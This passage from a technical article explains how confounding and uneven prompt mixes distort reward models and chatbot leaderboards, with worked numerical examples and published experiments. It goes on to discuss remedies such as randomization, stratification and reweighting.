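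None of these methods can solve the problem in the example where A was compared with B only on hard prompts and B with C only on easy ones. The model has to estimate four gaps, two for each type of prompt, but the votes measure only two. Avelar Menendez and colleagues exclude such data by requiring enough variation in the prompts across comparisons. A neural network would still give an answer by generalizing from other systems and prompts.

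### Prompts written by the people who judge them

Reward models can have a related problem even though their input doesn't identify which system wrote a response. Chatbot users often judge the answers to their own prompts. Their aims and expertise affect both what they ask and what they prefer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the person. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as confounding, in which a hidden common cause distorts an apparent effect. Its example is medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like detailed, technical answers.

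Suppose experts prefer the more detailed of two answers 80% of the time and other users do so 30% of the time, regardless of the prompt. Each group casts half the votes, but experts write 90% of the hard prompts and 10% of the easy ones.

| Prompts and judges | Votes from experts | Detailed answer wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard prompts, judged by their writers | 90% | 75% |
| Easy prompts, judged by their writers | 10% | 35% |
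| Either kind, judged by random people | 50% | 55% |

Difficulty has no effect on anyone's preference here, but a reward model trained on the first two rows would learn to score detailed answers higher on hard prompts and short answers higher on easy ones. It would still predict votes well as long as the same kinds of people kept asking the same kinds of question. But if a novice asked a hard question, it would score the detailed answer higher, even though novices usually prefer the shorter one.

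Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't solve this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt rarely just raises or lowers the rewards of all answers by the same amount. For instance, the best length for an answer depends on whether the user wants a summary or a story.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of confounding on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests and those who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for harmlessness on the ordinary requests and for helpfulness on the provocative ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed in these labels to vary the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matched the standard used to judge the answers, from 50% to 100%. They gave each reward model the standard to use.

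When prompt and aim always matched in training, as in the original data, all three reward models were less than 55% accurate on mismatched examples. Accuracy rose as the match in the training data weakened. Giving the network a separate output for each aim also helped, as did penalizing it during training when its internal representation of the text revealed the aim. Both remedies require the developer to know each annotator's aim, which ordinary chat data don't record.

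Another of their experiments shows why a standard test might miss such problems. The correct label depended on how truthful each answer was and how well it followed instructions, and the researchers varied how strongly these two qualities were correlated in the training data.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar test data | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
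| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy barely fell on similar data, so a developer who tested only on such data would see little wrong. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

### Random allocation, separate fits and reweighting

Random allocation can address both problems. Drawing the pair of systems at random for each prompt gives every pair the same mix of prompts on average, which prevents misleading chains of comparisons. Drawing the annotator at random breaks the link between what people ask and what they like. Chatbot Arena can randomize the systems but not the annotators, because its visitors judge responses to their own prompts.

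Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomized experiments across a representative population the gold standard. But people who judge a stranger's prompt may not know what the writer wanted, and few can judge an expert's question, so their labels may be noisier. Random allocation also does not determine which mix of prompts to use. In the first example, A still comes out behind under random pairing if 80% of the prompts are easy.

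Stratification means fitting a separate ranking for each type of prompt. *RSI Arena* follows the Arena site in rating systems with web search separately, because answers built on search results and citations differ in style from ordinary chat answers. Separate rankings show where the order of systems differs between prompt types, but they need many votes. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Requests about the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts, so a ranking for SQL would require 500,000 to 830,000 votes overall. Narrower types would need even more. Within a broad type, pairs of systems can still face different mixes of prompts, though to a lesser degree. For example, some pairs may get harder SQL questions than others.

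Reweighting produces a single score for a stated mix of prompts. If $\hat p_k$ is A's share of wins on prompts of type $k$, and $q_k$ is the share of that type in the mix of interest, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_k q_k \, \hat p_k.$$

Suppose a company has 800 votes on easy prompts and 200 on hard ones, but 80% of its own users' prompts are hard. To match that mix, each hard vote gets a weight of 4 and each easy vote a weight of 0.25, which moves the estimate from 48% to 57%. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the 200 hard votes. The 1,000 votes are only as informative as about 310 votes on the company's own mix.

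Weights can't make up for missing comparisons, and they correct only for measured differences. If the company's hard prompts are mostly about law and the hard prompts in the sample are mostly about math, matching the share of hard prompts won't make the result relevant to the company.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard can do the reweighting without sorting prompts into types. It predicts the win rates for each prompt in the company's history, averages them, and fits one Bradley–Terry ranking to the averages. In tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to bring this ranking close to one fitted to actual votes. The company needs no votes on those prompts, but it has to trust the network's predictions.

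Even with a fixed mix of prompts and perfect predictions, the ranking can depend on what the developer averages. Suppose A wins 72% of votes against B on 70% of the prompts and 2% on the rest. A wins 51% overall, so it ranks above B. Averaging the utility gaps instead puts A 0.51 points behind B, which corresponds to winning 38% of votes. Averaging win rates suits a company that wants to please as many users as possible, while averaging utilities gives more weight to the prompts on which A fails badly.
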